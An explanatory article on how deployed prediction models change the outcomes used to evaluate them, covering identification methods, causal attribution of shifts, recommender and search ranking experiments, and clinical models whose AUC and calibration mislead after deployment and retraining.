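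Take an invented bank that predicts default from one feature, an applicant's existing debt x in thousands of euros. Its model predicts a default risk of ŷ = 2x per cent, and the bank charges more interest when ŷ is higher. The actual default rate turns out to be 3x per cent. Two explanations fit the records perfectly:

default rate = 3x
default rate = x + ŷ

Under the first explanation, debt causes all the defaults. Under the second, debt causes a third of them, and the interest that follows from the prediction causes the rest. An applicant who owes 5,000 euros has a 15% chance of default under both. But if the bank switched to a model that predicts ŷ = x, this chance would stay at 15% under the first explanation and fall to 10% under the second. More records wouldn't show which explanation is right, because every applicant with the same debt received the same prediction.

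Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that this problem is general. They want to recover

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the average outcome for people with features x if someone set their prediction to ŷ. The "do" distinguishes setting a prediction from finding people who happened to receive it. If predictions affect outcomes and the deployed model is a fixed function of the features, the records don't determine M.

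The problem remains if an analyst ignores the predictions and fits a model to features and outcomes only. If outcomes contain a term αŷ, where ŷ is the prediction, replacing the predictor raises the analyst's squared error by α² times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. In the second explanation, α is 1 and the bank's old and new predictions for the applicant who owes 5,000 euros differ by 5 points, so the analyst's forecast of 15% is 5 points too high.

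### Variation that the features don't explain

An evaluator can recover the effect of predictions on outcomes if the predictions vary in a way that the features' direct effect can't explain. Randomness is the simplest source of such variation. Some organisations add noise to published predictions to protect privacy, so people with the same features receive different predictions and an evaluator can compare their outcomes. As in off-policy estimation, the old predictions must overlap with the new ones. If the noise is at most 1 point, for example, the evaluator can assess only new models whose predictions stay within 1 point of the old ones.

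A fixed model can also provide the variation if it is more complicated than the direct effect of the features. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call this condition overparameterisation. Suppose the bank's model predicts ŷ = 2x + 0.1x², where x is debt, and the evaluator knows that the direct effect of debt on the default rate is linear. Any curvature in the default rate must then come from the predictions. If the observed rate is 3x + 0.1x², the coefficient on ŷ must be 1 to account for the squared term, which leaves x as the direct effect of debt.

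When a component sorts cases into a few classes, an evaluator can also estimate feedback by comparing cases just above and below a cutoff. Suppose the bank labels applicants "high risk" if they owe more than 5,000 euros. Someone who owes 4,990 euros is almost the same as someone who owes 5,010, but they get different labels. If the default rate jumps from 12% to 15% at the cutoff, the label adds about 3 percentage points to the default rate there. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. To apply the same estimate to applicants far from the cutoff, the evaluator must assume that the label's effect doesn't depend on how much an applicant owes.

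Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this on US census income data. The features were real, but a formula generated the predictions' effect on outcomes. The researchers trained a second model to forecast outcomes from the features and the logged predictions, then scored it on data generated under a new predictor. They had trained the new predictor on shuffled labels, so it differed greatly from the old one.

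When the old predictor was a fixed linear function, including its predictions as an input to the second model made the forecasts worse than leaving them out, even with 200,000 training cases. The second model had learned to scale up the logged prediction and ignore the features, which failed as soon as the predictions came from a different predictor. Adding even a little noise to the old predictor, giving it squared terms or rounding its outputs made the forecasts as accurate as those of a model trained directly on the new data.

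These results show that ordinary machine learning can find the effect when the conditions hold. The formula was built to meet those conditions, so the results are not evidence of how often real systems meet them. With only 5,000 training cases, errors grew as the new predictor differed more from the old one, and the researchers recommend the method mainly for small updates.

### Which conditions an evaluator can check

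Randomness is the easiest to verify. The evaluator can find out from the software's code or logs whether it added noise and how much, and can run the new model on old cases to see whether its predictions fall within the range the noise covered.

The evaluator can also see a cutoff, but can only partly test the assumption that nothing else changes there. The evaluator can check whether recorded characteristics such as income jump at 5,000 euros, and whether suspiciously many applicants owe just under that amount, but would not notice an unrecorded rule with the same cutoff, such as a compulsory interview with a debt adviser.

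Overparameterisation is the least convincing basis for a claim about feedback. The evaluator can inspect the deployed model, but the condition also concerns the direct effect of the features, which is part of what the evaluator is trying to find out. If debt itself has a nonlinear effect on defaults, then 3x + 0.1x² could fit the bank's records even if the predictions have no effect.

Variation that looks random can be misleading too. If a loan officer adjusts scores after meeting each applicant, people with the same debt get different scores, but the adjustments may reflect real differences in risk.

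The proofs also assume that the model doesn't change who applies or what their features are, and that the prediction for one person doesn't affect another person's outcome. None of the methods works without stored predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that benchmark datasets rarely include them, although storing a number with each case is easy.

### Dividing a change among its causes

Sometimes the records cover two periods and the evaluator wants to know why a model did worse in the second. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide the change in performance among the parts of a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable in the graph has a mechanism, which is its distribution given its direct causes. For any set C of mechanisms, let

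Val(C) = performance with the mechanisms in C as they are now and the rest as they were − original performance.

No one has observed most of these mixtures, so the method estimates them by reweighting the old records. It then assigns each mechanism its Shapley value, which is its share of the joint result under a rule from game theory. This share is the amount Val changes when that mechanism changes, averaged over every possible order in which the mechanisms could change one at a time.

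The same rule can divide the rise in clicks from the earlier amplification example. There, an outside event of size 1 and a loop gain of 0.5 together raised clicks by 2, measured from a starting point with neither the event nor the loop.

| Order of changes | Credit to the event | Credit to the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Event, then loop | 1 | 1 |
| Loop, then event | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.5 |

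The credits now add up to 2, whereas removing each cause separately gave shares that added up to 150%. But to decide whether to cut the loop, the site needs to know that cutting it while the event continues lowers clicks by 1. The loop's credit of 0.5 is not the effect of any action the site could take.

The credits also depend on the starting point. If the loop was already running before the event, only the event has changed, so the event receives the full credit of 2 and the loop receives none, even though cutting the loop would halve the rise.

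Zhang and colleagues assume that the evaluator knows the causal graph, and they give an example in which two different graphs produce the same loss of performance. A hypothetical factory illustrates the effect of using the wrong graph. Its model predicts the wear on machines, Y, as half their vibration, X. Wear causes vibration, and X equals Y plus random noise, where Y and the noise each have variance 1. As the machines age, average wear rises from 0 to 2, and the model's mean squared error rises from 0.5 to 1.5. With the correct graph, the evaluator attributes the whole increase to the change in wear.

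Now suppose the evaluator draws the arrow from vibration to wear. In the old records, machines with vibration X had average wear of 0.5X, and in the new ones they have 0.5X + 1. The relationship seems to have changed, so the evaluator attributes the whole increase to it and none to the change in vibration. Because the arrow is wrong, the evaluator might mistake background shift for feedback, concluding that mechanics acting on the predictions had altered how the machines wear out when the machines had only got older.

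Records alone generally can't show which way a causal arrow points. An engineer can draw the arrow from wear to vibration because wear is known to cause vibration, but in a recommender, interest leads to clicks and clicks may also build interest. The method's graphs don't allow cycles, so the evaluator has to draw such a loop as a chain through time, in which today's clicks affect tomorrow's placement, which affects tomorrow's clicks.

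The method also assumes that the graph includes every relevant variable, that mechanisms change independently, and that the new data stay within the range of the old. Feedback can violate the last two assumptions, because it may change one mechanism in response to another and push the system into states that no old record contains.

### Tracing a shift through the software

A graph of customers and their behaviour leaves out the software that records them. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose drawing both. Their example is a company that predicts which customers are likely to leave and sends some of them promotions. If the ranking of promotions suddenly shifts, the search for the cause has up to three steps:

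1. A map of the whole system links the main outputs of the data pipeline, the models and the application that decides whom to contact. Attribution, for example by Shapley values, points to the subsystem where the shift began.
2. A detailed map of that subsystem includes its settings and faults, such as stale data or errors in reading activity logs. If one of these explains the shift, the source is internal and the search ends.
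3. If the shift is already present in the first data to enter the pipeline, the team turns to a map of the environment. A service outage, for instance, might explain why customers were less active.

If no known outside cause explains the shift, the result is "cannot determine", because an internal fault or an unrecorded outside cause could be responsible. Allowing this result is sensible, since a method that always gives a cause will sometimes give the wrong one.

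The maps help evaluators rule out faults that resemble a change in behaviour, like the mix-up of image formats in the silent trial of the kidney model. But a change that starts outside the software may be an effect of the model rather than background shift. For example, customers might use the company's app less because the model caused them to receive too many promotions. The map includes an arrow from the decision to contact a customer to the promotion the customer receives. To reveal this loop, it would also need an arrow from promotions to later activity. Leest and colleagues present a research plan with illustrative scenarios, so the maps' value in a running system is still unknown.

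### Bots that copy real viewers

Outsiders who suspect that YouTube's recommendations push people towards extreme videos can't see its logs. They can ask volunteers to share what they watched, but this doesn't reveal what YouTube recommended. If they send bots to click on recommendations, they still don't know what a real person would have watched.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) combined the two approaches in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They chose 125 viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 people in the United States whose desktop browsing a research company had tracked from October 2021 to December 2022. Thirty-two of the histories came from viewers of mostly centrist news, and 93 came from people who watched far-right videos to varying degrees.

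For each history, four bots with their own accounts first watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same evidence about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. Of the other three, one always took the top video in the sidebar ("up next"), one took a random video from the sidebar, and one took a random video from the homepage. With repetitions, the experiment produced 1,304 viewing paths.

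The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel. The scale has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08, and scores of 0.16 or more count as far right. They compared the real person's videos with those of each rule-following bot. A positive gap means the person watched more partisan videos than the recommender supplied.

| Rule | Baseline gap | Added gap per far-right video among the first 60 |
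|---|---|---|
| Up next | 0.029 | 0.003 |
| Random sidebar | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| Random homepage | 0.047 | 0.002 |

The baseline is a regression intercept, so it is not the average gap across users. The last column matters more for heavy viewers. Under the up-next rule, watching 30 far-right videos in the first phase would widen the gap by about 0.09, more than one standard deviation. For viewers of centrist news, the person and the bots differed little.

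Viewers' preferences therefore explained more of the partisan viewing than the platform's behaviour did, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that the recommender had, if anything, a moderating effect. They found the same pattern for people who had just watched several far-right videos in quick succession. Such bursts predict more partisan viewing later, but bots with the same bursts in their histories did not get correspondingly partisan recommendations.

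The study is good evidence against the claim that anyone who just follows the recommendations ends up with more extreme videos. It provides less evidence about the feedback effect as defined earlier, the difference between publishing outputs and withholding them, because the real people also saw recommendations and may have chosen some of their later videos from them. The experiment compares the videos people chose while seeing recommendations with a path determined by the recommender alone, so it doesn't show what the same people would have watched without any recommendations.

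A bot also follows a fixed rule, whereas a person who watched 60 videos from the sidebar might come to like them and search for more. The tastes that the study attributes to users may partly come from years of earlier recommendations. The bots measure how the platform responds to viewing, but not the other half of the feedback loop, which is how recommendations change users' tastes.

A second experiment measured that half directly. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's history. Within about 30 videos of the switch, the sidebar recommendations looked like a centrist's. The homepage recommendations also became neutral on average by then, but they still included a few far-right videos after 90. When the bots had first watched 120 far-right videos instead of 30, the homepage took longer to adjust, but the sidebar did not.

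The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, which may have affected how YouTube responded. The histories exclude mobile phones, and the results apply only to YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend less "borderline" content. No one can rerun the earlier version to check whether complaints about it were right.

### How far a platform can push people

Outsiders can also ask what a platform is able to do, whether or not it does it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power over a population U as

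P = max over f of (1/|U|) Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is the data about person u under the current system, such as what u clicks on, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, such as deploying a new ranking. The distance between them measures how much that person's behaviour changes. Performative power is the largest average change that any available action could cause.

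No one can try every action, but the effect of any single action is a lower bound on the largest possible effect. Hardt and colleagues swap the top two items on a page. A ranking system displays items in order of score, so a tiny change in score reverses two items that are nearly tied. Comparing near-ties on either side of the reversal shows the effect of position, much as the bank's cutoff shows the effect of its label.

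Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015) had already used such comparisons to study search advertising. They found that an ad in the second slot gets an average of 0.0233 clicks per impression, and that moving it to the first slot would add 0.0048, or 21%. By the reasoning of Hardt and colleagues, the search engine's performative power over clicks is at least 0.0048.

Adding up effects on single searches in this way assumes that what one person sees doesn't affect what others click on. The bound also concerns what the firm could do and doesn't show whether its ranking pushes anyone in a particular direction. Like the clicks by position at the fashion shop, it doesn't establish a complete feedback loop.

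### Randomising search results from outside

A later experiment measured how a result's position affects clicks in live searches, without the search engine's cooperation. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension called Powermeter that can rearrange the results page before the user sees it. For each new search, the extension randomly chose whether to leave the page alone, swap two results, or hide ads or shopping boxes. This took about 40 milliseconds. From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks, of which the researchers analysed 45,625.

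On Google, the first result received 43% of clicks in its usual position and 24% when swapped with the second, a loss of 44%. Moving it to third place reduced its clicks by 63%. The loss was 66% when the researchers combined a swap with the effect of ads and shopping boxes, but this estimate uses only the roughly 3% of searches that normally display such a box. The effect of a swap appeared larger on Bing, but the Bing data included only about 500 clicks.

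Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks. A search engine that judged its ranking by clicks would therefore find support for whichever of these orders it used. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe the orders as close to performatively stable. The clicks still contained some information about quality, because Google's first choice received more clicks in first place than the other results did there. But an evaluator could detect this only by comparing different orders.

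The experiment grew out of a European Commission case against Google, which had moved rival shopping services down its results and displayed its own in a prominent box. The researchers use an example to estimate how such a change could affect a rival. In it, 80% of the visits that reach a site through links come from Google, and the site was among the top two results for 70% of those. If the change reduces the site's clicks in those positions by about 53%, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic from links. The 80% and 70% are assumptions, although the Commission found that Google supplied up to 82% of visits to some comparison sites.

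Because the extension assigned arrangements at random, unmeasured differences between searches can't explain the results. But the volunteers were people the researchers knew or had contacted, so other users might respond differently. The percentages are shares of recorded clicks, so they exclude searches that ended without a click.

The design measures only short-run effects. It assumes that a rearranged page doesn't change how someone behaves in later searches, which is plausible when the changes are small and vary from one search to the next. If a search engine kept a worse ranking for a year, users might learn to scroll further or switch to a competitor, and site owners might redesign their pages to climb back up. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoided larger changes because an experiment on Bing in the Commission's case had to stop after a week when the quality of results suffered.

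Without randomisation, even a large panel leaves the cause unclear. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed 900 people through 68,879 different Google searches. Those who saw an AI Overview, a summary that Google generates from web pages, were less likely to click on a link to another site. The summary may have answered their question, or Google may show summaries mainly for questions with short answers, in which case those people might have clicked less anyway. The researchers also retrieved the results pages on two days in April 2025 instead of recording them during each search, so some people may have seen a different page. Researchers could measure how much the summaries reduce clicks to other sites by using a browser extension to hide them on a random half of searches.

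## Clinical prediction models after deployment

Hospitals use prediction models to estimate a patient's risk of death, sepsis or readmission, and doctors may choose a treatment partly based on that estimate. The treatment then changes the outcome that the hospital later uses to check the prediction. As a result, a model's measured accuracy can rise when the model harms patients and fall when it helps them.

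The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (called the AUROC in the silent trials). It is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who had the predicted outcome above a random patient who did not, with a tie counting as half. The AUC measures how well the model ranks patients (discrimination), but not whether, for example, 30% of the patients with a predicted probability of 30% have the outcome (calibration).

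### More deaths and a higher AUC

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours, which kill sooner, also respond better to radiation. The centre therefore stops treating the patients who benefit and continues treating those who don't.

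Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slower-growing ones. If everyone gets radiotherapy, 30% of the first group and 70% of the second survive. Without radiotherapy, survival in the first group falls to 10%.

| | Fast-growing | Slow-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 30 survive, 70 die | 70 survive, 30 die | 0.70 |
| Only slow-growing treated | 10 survive, 90 die | 70 survive, 30 die | 0.81 |

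Before the change there are 100 survivors and 100 deaths, which makes 10,000 pairs of one survivor and one patient who died. The model ranks a pair correctly when the survivor had a slow-growing tumour and the other patient a fast-growing one, as in 70 × 70 = 4,900 pairs. In another 4,200 pairs both patients had the same kind of tumour, so they tie, and each tie counts as half. The AUC is (4,900 + 2,100)/10,000 = 0.70. After the change there are 80 survivors and 120 deaths, which makes 9,600 pairs. The model ranks 6,300 of them correctly and 3,000 tie, so the AUC is (6,300 + 1,500)/9,600 = 0.81.

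The model's prediction is self-fulfilling. Twenty more patients have died, and the model appears more accurate because their deaths widened the gap between the groups.

### Fewer events and a lower AUC

For example, a model might predict heart attacks in patients who have not been getting preventive treatment. Of 100 high-risk patients, 40 have a heart attack, and of 100 low-risk patients, 10 do. After the hospital introduces the model, doctors treat the high-risk group and halve its heart attack rate to 20%.

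| | High-risk | Low-risk | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one treated | 40 events | 10 events | 0.70 |
| Only high-risk treated | 20 events | 10 events | 0.60 |

The first AUC comes from 3,600 correct pairs and 3,300 ties out of 7,500, and the second from 1,800 correct pairs and 2,500 ties out of 5,100. The doctors have prevented 20 heart attacks, but the groups are now more alike and so harder to tell apart. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw the model, and then those 20 heart attacks would no longer be prevented.

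*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a self-defeating prediction on a hospital ward. A model predicts that a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours, so doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure does not fall. The warning was useful, but it appears in the hospital's records as a false alarm.

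### When accurate predictions cause harm

The proofs by van Amsterdam and colleagues cover a general version of these two examples. They assume a binary outcome, a binary treatment and one binary feature, such as fast or slow growth. Before the model is deployed, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only the group whose predicted probability is above a threshold. The proofs also assume that the mix of patients stays the same and that neither group is certain to have or avoid the outcome.

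Under these assumptions, the AUC stays the same or rises if the treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups. It falls if the treatment makes that outcome less likely in both. The model harms a group if it leads doctors to withdraw a treatment that helped the group, or to start one that hurts it. Only one group's treatment changes, so the direction of the AUC reveals whether that group's outcomes improved:

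| Predicted outcome | Treated before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, such as survival | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Good, such as survival | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The level of the AUC before deployment does not matter. A model that did very well in every earlier validation can still be harmful.

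van Amsterdam and colleagues also calculated results for many combinations of risks and treatment effects. Harmful self-fulfilling predictions occurred without extreme treatment effects, and sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1. They used no patient data, so the calculations show that the problem can arise under ordinary conditions but not how often it does.

They recommend the table only for working out whether a hospital did harm by deploying a model without a proper evaluation, not for evaluating new models. Doctors rarely treat everyone or no one, and the AUC can change for other reasons. In the Stanford silent trial, one model's AUC fell by 0.08 even though no doctor saw its predictions. That drop is more than half as large as the one in the heart attack example.

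Calibration is more informative, because it gets worse in both examples. The cancer model predicts 30% survival for a group in which 10% now survive, and the heart attack model predicts a 40% risk for a group in which 20% now have a heart attack. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only if no group's treatment changes or the changes have no effect. They conclude that a model that stays calibrated is useless for treatment decisions.

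A loss of calibration does not show whether patients are better off. In both examples the observed rate is 20 points below the prediction, which is a bad result if the model predicts survival and a good one if it predicts heart attacks. A model with more than one feature can also stay calibrated even when its use affects patients. If a treatment helps half of the patients with a given score and hurts the other half equally, the average outcome at that score doesn't change.

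### Retraining on treated patients

Hospitals often retrain a model that has lost calibration. In the radiotherapy example, the retrained model would predict 10% survival for fast-growing tumours, which is correct as long as no one treats them. Retraining would therefore remove the miscalibration, which was the only warning sign. The new records also contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, whose outcomes could have shown that radiotherapy helps.

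Balcarcel and colleagues describe a similar spiral for ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In their hypothetical example, a model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 predicts 9% survival for a patient with lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only when predicted survival is above 10%, so such patients go without it and die. The model retrained on the next five years of data predicts 0%. Even if ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital has no records of transplant patients who benefited.

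When predictions are self-defeating, retraining can undo their benefit. The retrained heart attack model predicts a 20% risk for the high-risk group. If doctors treat only patients above 30%, they stop treating this group, and its heart attack rate returns to 40%. The next retrained model predicts 40%, and treatment resumes. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) calls this naive updating, because each new score replaces the old one without accounting for the treatment the old one prompted. It shows that, under the paper's assumptions, the predictions either settle or oscillate.

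Predictions that stabilize after repeated retraining can be misleading too. Suppose doctors respond in proportion to the predicted risk, so that the high-risk group's heart attack rate is 40% minus half of the predicted risk. Successive models predict 40%, 20%, 30%, 25%, approaching 26.7%. A model that predicts 26.7% is performatively stable and perfectly calibrated, but the untreated risk is still 40%. The first model was badly calibrated in use, but it had brought the actual rate down to 20%, so replacing it with the stable model leads to almost seven more heart attacks per 100 high-risk patients.

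*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulates repeated retraining with 31,269 real intensive-care records from one US hospital. About 10% of the patients died. A model predicts which patients will die. When it flags a patient who survived, the doctor may believe the prediction and give palliative care instead of treatment, in which case the researchers change the recorded outcome to death. After each batch of patients, they retrain the model and reset its threshold to keep the false positive rate, the share of survivors it flags, at a chosen level.

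When the initial false positive rate was 20% and doctors always believed the model, the false positive rate on unaltered test records kept rising, while the AUC remained stable. In a simplified example, 900 of 1,000 patients would survive, and the model flags 180 of them. These 180 enter the records as deaths, which leaves 720 recorded survivors. To flag 20% of those, the hospital has to lower the threshold so that the model flags another 144 patients. The next model therefore flags 324 of the 900, or 36%, and the one after that flags 49%. The AUC stays the same because the order in which the model ranks patients doesn't change.

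The calculation uses only the newest records. Adam and colleagues found that retraining on all the data, including records from before deployment, slowed the increase. Retraining on the past year alone was one of the worst methods, although researchers who had earlier studied the same hospital's data recommended it for adapting quickly to a new records system.

Adam and colleagues also ran the simulation in calendar order. A model trained on data up to 1997 and never updated did much worse than one updated every year with unaltered outcomes, but better than one updated every year with outcomes that the model had altered. So whether a hospital should retrain its model depends on how strongly the model has affected the hospital's records, which the hospital usually doesn't know. The simulation assumes an extreme response, since every false alarm that a doctor believes ends in death. Adam and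 colleagues report that sceptical doctors greatly reduce the problem.

The altered records can also affect other models. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* summarises a simulation study of this problem from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. A model that helps doctors prevent sepsis also prevents some deaths from it. If the hospital later trains a model to predict death, the training data will understate how dangerous the early signs of sepsis are.

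### The Scottish emergency-admission score

Scotland faced this problem when it updated SPARRA, a score that predicts a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Public Health Scotland has calculated version 3 scores every month since 2012 or 2013 for almost the whole population, and general practitioners (GPs) can look up their patients' scores. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission in Scotland* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4, which was trained on records of about 4.8 million residents from 2013 to 2018, when GPs could already see and act on version 3 scores.

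Suppose version 3 of the model estimates a patient's risk at 40%, and the GP arranges extra care that lowers it to 25%. Version 4, trained on such patients, estimates the risk at 25%. If version 4 simply replaced version 3, the GP might cancel the extra care, and the risk would return to 40%.

Liley and colleagues say that GPs would ideally see and act on the version 3 score, then do the same with version 4. Because this is impractical, they propose giving GPs the higher of the two scores. In the example, the GP would still see 40%. On the Scottish data, using the higher score gave slightly worse AUC and calibration than using version 4 alone.

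Using the higher score protects patients whose risk looks low only because of earlier care. But it keeps any overestimates from version 3, and the combined score won't reflect a real fall in risk since 2012 if version 3 doesn't detect it. It also postpones the problem, because versions 3 and 4 will both have shaped the data used to train a fifth version.

Liley and colleagues could not measure how much version 3 had changed admissions, because it was available throughout Scotland. This also makes their comparison of versions 3 and 4 harder to interpret. Version 4 had an AUC of 0.799 and version 3 had 0.781, and the 50,000 people version 4 ranked highest included about 4,000 more who were later admitted or died than the 50,000 version 3 ranked highest. Some of this advantage may exist because GPs prevented admissions among the people version 3 had ranked highest.

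Retraining may not always be urgent. A test version trained on data up to May 2014 predicted admissions about as well in 2017 as in 2015, as long as it had up-to-date patient records.

### Changes observed in a running system

In the studies of heart attacks, radiotherapy and retraining above, the doctors' responses are invented or simulated. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools in clinical settings* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) instead examines predictions that two models made in real time at Vanderbilt University Medical Center.

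One model predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. During its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 that number rose to about 136 because the hospital had started using the model on a much broader group of patients. Among the original group, the number was 22. Successful prevention could also raise the number, but it would have to eliminate about 86% of cases to produce an increase this large.

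The other model predicts readmission within 30 days. The ratio of actual to predicted readmissions showed no significant trend for two and a half years, and then may have started to fall. Davis and colleagues point out that a fall could reflect better care or worse calibration. The records alone aren't enough to tell which, and they don't include readmissions to other hospitals. Davis and colleagues list separating a model's own effects from other changes as an unsolved problem.

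### Withholding predictions from random patients

A hospital can evaluate a model in use in several ways, which answer different questions:

| Method | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold predictions from random patients | Accuracy without the model's influence, and the effect of showing a prediction | Some patients may lose a benefit |
| Give the model to random units or hospitals | The effect on patients' outcomes | Slow and expensive |
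| Compare outcomes before and after launch | The total change in outcomes | Other changes at the same time |
| Correct the records for treatment | Accuracy without the model's influence | Requires the true effect of the treatment |

If a hospital withholds the model's predictions for randomly chosen patients, those patients get the care they would have had without the model. The hospital can use their outcomes to test the predictions without distortion from the model's influence on care, and can repeat the test as conditions change. Running the model before launch without showing doctors its predictions provides the same kind of data, but only for that period.

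*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) studies a milder form of this approach in simulation. Its models, like those in the Stanford silent trial, discourage blood tests with predictable results, so those results are missing when doctors follow the advice. Some doctors will ignore the advice, but they may do so because of information about the patient that the model lacks, so the tests they order anyway are not a random sample. The paper proposes choosing which tests go ahead using only the model's output and a random number. If one in five of the predictable tests goes ahead at random, the evaluator can count each of those results five times to recover the original AUC.

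In the preprint *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) object on ethical grounds to withholding predictions. Once doctors rely on a model, it becomes part of the standard of care. Patients without a prediction may be at greater risk, or get less than their fair share of attention. In the heart attack example, withholding predictions from 100 high-risk patients would lead to 20 preventable heart attacks.

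One reply is that this objection holds only if the model helps. In the radiotherapy example, withholding predictions from 100 patients with fast-growing tumours would save 20 lives. Balcarcel and colleagues similarly criticise the rush to build models into hospital software as if deployment carried no risk. This reply is convincing for a model that no one has tested in a trial, but much weaker once a trial has found a benefit, even though that benefit may later fade.

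A hospital can reduce the harm from withholding predictions by withholding them from fewer patients. With 1,000 high-risk patients a year, withholding 5% of predictions would affect 50 people and cause about 10 preventable heart attacks. But the estimated heart attack rate among those 50 would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the hospital could miss a moderate decline in the model's performance. Withholding predictions is easier to justify when little is at stake, such as an unnecessary blood test, or during a gradual launch, when some wards would have to wait for the model anyway and the hospital can choose them by lottery.

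Adam and colleagues warn that doctors may stop trusting a model if its randomised decisions treat two similar patients differently. Withholding predictions avoids part of this problem, because doctors see either the real prediction or none.

### Trials of the model as an intervention

van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best way to show that a model is safe to deploy. The researchers randomly choose which doctors, wards or hospitals get the model, then compare the outcomes of all their patients. Randomising whole units means that a doctor does not switch between having predictions and not having them, which could influence how the doctor treats patients without one. In the radiotherapy example, half of the patients would survive in units without the model and 40% in units with it. The trial would reveal the harm even though the AUC is higher in the units with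 the model.

A cluster-randomised trial, like a cluster-randomised A/B test, needs more participants than one that randomises each prediction separately. Balcarcel and colleagues add that trials are expensive, can take several years and are sometimes unethical. Treatments may change or the developer may retrain the model before the results arrive, and the results may not apply to other hospitals.

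A trial tests the model together with the decisions and treatment that follow its predictions. If outcomes don't improve, the predictions may be poor, the doctors may have ignored them, or there may be no effective treatment. Recording how often doctors follow the predictions helps separate these explanations. Comparing outcomes before and after launch has the same difficulty, and the result also includes any changes over that period that the model didn't cause.

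Another option is to build a model that predicts each patient's outcome with and without treatment. For fast-growing tumours it would predict 30% survival with radiotherapy and 10% without, so doctors would know whom to treat. Such a model requires data from trials, or records that include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

### Correcting the records for treatment

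Ansari and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require withholding predictions. They first demonstrate the problem using a published model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. Its AUC on the original records was 0.86. They then simulated extra treatment for patients the model had flagged, and removed the bad outcomes that the treatment would have prevented. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the measured AUC fell, although the predictions were the same. It reached 0.24, worse than guessing, at the extreme end of the simulation, where nearly every flagged patient gets a treatment that nearly always works.

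Their correction estimates how well the model would have predicted outcomes if no one had acted on it. It begins with the model's effect on the overall event rate:

e = (average treatment effect × share treated) after launch − (average treatment effect × share treated) before launch.

Each treatment effect is an average over the patients who got the treatment. The method assumes that the model affects patients only through its alerts, and that alerts affect outcomes only through treatment. The corrected measures are then

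share of alerts followed by an event = P(event | alert) − e/P(alert)

share of events with an alert = 1 − P(event | no alert) × P(no alert)/(P(event) − e).

The first measure is positive predictive value, and the second is sensitivity. A similar formula gives specificity, the share of patients without an event who had no alert.

In the heart attack example, no one was treated before launch. Afterwards, half of the 200 patients were treated, which lowered their risk by 20 percentage points, so e = −0.20 × 0.5 = −0.10. The correction restores the positive predictive value from an observed 20% to 0.20 + 0.10/0.5 = 40%. Sensitivity rises from an observed 67% to 80%, and specificity from 53% to 60%. With only two risk groups, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it returns to 0.70.

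Ansari and colleagues tested the method on 1,000,000 simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians, over 100 runs in which the clinicians gave different weight to the alerts. When the alerts raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected estimates had relative errors of about 40% for sensitivity and about 65% for positive predictive value. The corrected estimates stayed close to the true values in all four scenarios, including one in which another new tool also increased treatment. Estimates became unstable at high thresholds, where there were few alerts.

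The main difficulty in a real hospital is estimating the treatment's true effect. If the hospital in the heart attack example estimated that treatment lowers risk by 10 points instead of 20, the corrected positive predictive value would be 30%, and an unchanged model would seem to have gotten worse. Such an error is likely if doctors give more treatment to patients who are sicker in ways the records don't capture, because the treatment then looks less effective than it is. The simulation does not test this case, because the information it gives only to clinicians does not affect whom they treat.

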